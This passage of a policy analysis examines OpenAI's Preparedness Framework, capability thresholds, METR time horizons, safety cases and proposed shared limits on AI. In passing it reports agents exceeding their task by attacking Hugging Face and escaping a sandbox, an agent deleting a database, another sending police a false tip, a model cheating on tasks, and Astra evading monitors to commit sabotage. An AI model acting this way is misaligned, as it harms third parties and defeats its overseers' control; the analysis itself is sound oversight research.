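Failed tests are weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. If a model fails all 50 of its attempts to break into a practice network, it could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on ability, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. The post recommends a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better the model would do with better methods. If the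 dangerous level were a 50% success rate and better methods might add 20 points, the developer would act when tests showed 30%. OpenAI's framework specifies no such buffer, though the company promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

A developer can also act whenever it cannot rule a capability out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August and as Google DeepMind's instrumental-reasoning levels require. This is safer than waiting for proof, but as models outgrow the available tests, developers may be able to rule out less and less, until every new model counts as dangerous and the rule no longer distinguishes between them. Safety then depends on the quality of the safeguards, which a capability threshold does not measure.

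### Ability and tendency

A capability threshold can rank models in the wrong order for this risk. Claude Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise, but under such a threshold it would be rated at least as dangerous because it is more capable.

The best defense of basing thresholds on capability is that capability limits how much harm a model can do, and that a model's tendencies are much harder to measure. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because a model had behaved well would be relying on some of its least reliable evidence.

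OpenAI's framework does consider tendencies once a model has crossed a threshold. To show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough, OpenAI can argue that:

- the model is not capable of carrying out the harm by itself
- it applies human values consistently in new situations
- it follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm
- people and other models would detect and stop it
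- it lacks the access it would need

None of these held for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They could act alone, they recognized that the attack was unethical, they exceeded the limits of their task, nobody had applied the chain-of-thought monitors, and their sandbox had a way out. The list covers the right dangers, so applying it to the test might have revealed the problem.

The forum post questions the evidence that OpenAI would accept for some of these claims, including tests of a model's behaviour and the record of earlier models. A model that took a catastrophic action only rarely could pass such tests and then take the action after release. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly answers this concern, because better results on tests built from real incidents were accompanied by safer behaviour in use. But the misbehaviour in that case was frequent and fairly open,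 which made it much easier to test for.

Evidence of bad tendencies is more trustworthy than evidence of good ones, because one clear case can establish that a model will overstep in some situations. Developers could therefore add safeguards when a model has overstepped, but never remove them because it hasn't. OpenAI already does something similar for sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It includes propensity in its definitions of both, and finding either one obliges the company to be more careful.

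### The cyber threshold and the test stage

The threshold that led OpenAI to restrict Astra was for cybersecurity. This is a reasonable stand-in for some of the risk from autonomous agents, since breaking out of a sandbox takes hacking, but it doesn't cover harm an agent can do without hacking. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a valid access token, and the one that sent the police a false tip only had to fill in a form.

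The gap for automated AI research is more serious. At the High level for self-improvement, the framework's table requires only stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests also requiring safeguards against misalignment. Cotra's takeover scenario starts with agents doing research inside an AI company, where they could have extensive access without breaking in.

The framework's timing is also a problem, because most of its rules apply before a release, while the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI's method of measuring capability makes such tests riskier, because it calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best harness available. OpenAI needs the results to decide which safeguards a model requires, so it has to run the model with some safeguards off before it knows whether the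 model needs them.

The framework offers some protection at this stage. OpenAI can choose to assess a model partway through development, and a Critical model needs safeguards throughout development. A model with High cybersecurity skill, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, also needs protection against misaligned actions before "large-scale internal deployment". Tens of thousands of agents is large-scale, but OpenAI may not have counted a test as deployment. Developers could avoid the circular problem by making each test's containment strong enough for the strongest result they think it might produce. This depends on a good forecast, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company underestimated the model behind most of the attack.

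### Who decides, and do the promises last?

OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Outside organisations test a model's dangerous capabilities only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that the company will do whatever its leaders want, and doubts that the group or the board could stop them.

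How OpenAI staffs the work behind the framework has also been disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety. Both seem to agree that senior staff in different areas now hold these responsibilities, and to disagree about how to describe the change.

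Company insiders know their models best, and they have sometimes decided against their own commercial interest. OpenAI could have used the word "many" to argue that Astra was below the Critical level, but it chose not to. In November it also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that outside evaluators METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement, which has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook or hide a problem, but under the framework its leaders still decide how to respond.

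Companies have weakened some commitments before they became hard to keep. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that independent auditors would check its risk scores. According to the forum post, OpenAI ignored that promise, and the 2025 version replaced it with outside evaluation at the company's discretion, which the post calls "weaker but more honest". In the same version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

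OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The forum post supports this clause, mainly because the conditions require openness. Even if OpenAI meets them, the least careful developer could end up setting the standard that everyone else has to exceed.

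Revising a framework doesn't always weaken it. METR notes that these policies allow for updates as developers learn more, and OpenAI wrote its early frameworks before anyone had seen the dangers they describe. After July, OpenAI tightened its controls beyond what its framework required. These changes matter at least as much as the ones that loosened the framework, but they are voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them.

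### Could a time horizon be a threshold?

OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy, and a time horizon could provide one. It is a number that an outside organisation measures, it can be compared between companies, and it has grown steadily enough for a company to plan ahead. The table applies a hypothetical threshold of 24 hours to METR's estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon in hours (interval) | Best estimate over 24 hours? | Can METR's interval rule out 24 hours? |
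|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 (2.8–12) | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 (5.3–66) | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 (5–40) | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 (13–11,400) | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | Over 270 | Yes | No |

The decision rule matters as much as the threshold. A company that acted only when its best estimate passed 24 hours would not have restricted Opus 4.6, while one that acted whenever it could not rule out 24 hours would have restricted the model in February. A company that tests every six months also needs a margin for growth between tests. If horizons double every 110 days, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so the company would need to act when the horizon reaches about 7.6 hours.

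METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and is less likely to cross a threshold based on that figure. A safety threshold should probably use one of the higher estimates, since a model that reached the answer by breaking the rules still had the skill to do so.

Even a precise horizon would be a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. METR's tasks don't measure stealth, or what many agents can do together. A horizon would work better as a trigger for further testing than as a trigger for a halt. For example, each time the horizon doubles, a developer could be required to lengthen its tests for out-of-scope actions to match the length of the work people will give the agent.

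### Safety cases

Under a capability threshold, work usually continues until a test indicates danger. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must stop unless they can show that continuing is safe enough.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of a main claim about a particular system in a particular setting, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram, which makes it easier to find the step on which everything else depends.

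For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents will not harm anyone outside the company. One supporting claim could be that they can't reach the live internet, with the network design and the results of attempted escapes as evidence. Another could be that monitors would detect an escape in time. OpenAI's case for its September run made both supporting claims, and the company paused when the agents turned out to be able to reach the live internet.

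OpenAI published its guidelines for such cases on 28 September. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news story, gives the details. A case should cover three technical areas:

- Alignment training: staff and agents look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour.
- Containment: OpenAI secures the sandbox in several layers, keeps attacking it to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what agents do.
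- Monitoring: the system should catch nearly all known kinds of misalignment, and a training job pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

Someone other than the case's author then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case in performance reviews. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected training. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

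The automatic pause might not have helped in June, when staff responded to the alert but let the test continue. The rule about new flaws would have been more useful, because the alert was evidence that the agents could go where OpenAI believed they couldn't. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the methods behind it. They object mainly that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release. Aircraft are safe, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." By that standard, an AI developer that tests a finished model for dangerous behaviour and finds none has done only the last part of the work.

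They also find faults in the arguments. One published template uses test results as direct evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. A reader can't see why a system that fails those tests would also fail elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues warn that such documents can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do.

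Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a related but more sceptical argument. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe has a reason to overlook signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risks throughout development. OpenAI's dissent report seems designed to address Greenblatt's worry, though its author works for OpenAI.

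OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the main York objection, because they apply during training and cover the design of training tasks, which may have taught its models to probe their surroundings. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They argue that a company's organisation and culture matter more as its models become more capable. The summer's events support this argument, since the OpenAI leaders who could have kept the tests closed did not hear about the message board in time.

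Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. OpenAI shares that long-term goal, so the remaining dispute is whether training should continue in the meantime.

### OpenAI's shared limits

A careful company may lose ground to less careful ones, and OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed more specifically that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and that they be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

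*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This threshold fits the incidents better than a cybersecurity threshold because it applies to any agent that people can't supervise, whatever its skills. It would also raise immediate questions about Astra, which sometimes committed sabotage undetected when testers told it to evade the monitors.

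To measure progress toward the limits, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

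Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to judge a model's answers. But companies would have to use the same text, keep it out of training data and correct for the different ways their models divide text into tokens. More importantly, reinforcement learning or a better harness can make an agent much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's persistent research model was dangerous partly because of such training. Someone would also have to work out the perplexity at which people can no longer monitor a model, and there may be no single threshold.

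Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or how violations would be punished. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what it would require today. But the proposal also includes the idea that good alignment might not be enough, which most capability thresholds leave out. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's argument that even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." If OpenAI means this, a model could exceed the limit even if it behaved well.

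### Amodei's legal requirements

On the same day, Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

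This plan would address several objections to company frameworks. Developers would no longer be the only judges of their own models, they could not drop a requirement when it became expensive, and the rules would cover training as well as release. Amodei's proposal is clearer than OpenAI's about who would have the power to stop a company, but less clear about what people should try to preserve.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that large companies will help write rules that they can easily afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Anthropic already produces risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so much of the plan would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce this problem, but a newcomer would still face the rules once its models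 caught up.

It is also unclear who would have to prove what before officials could block training. If officials must show that a training run is dangerous, they will need evidence that only the company has. The law could instead require the company to submit a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. Officials would need enough expertise to recognize a weak argument, or the result would be the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues warn about.

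The waiting period is easier to enforce because it depends less on judgement, although someone must still decide which models are "much stronger". It is meant to prevent agents with undiscovered faults from helping to build their successors. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how hard the company looks for those faults. Anthropic's earliest break-ins went unnoticed for months because nobody had searched the transcripts.
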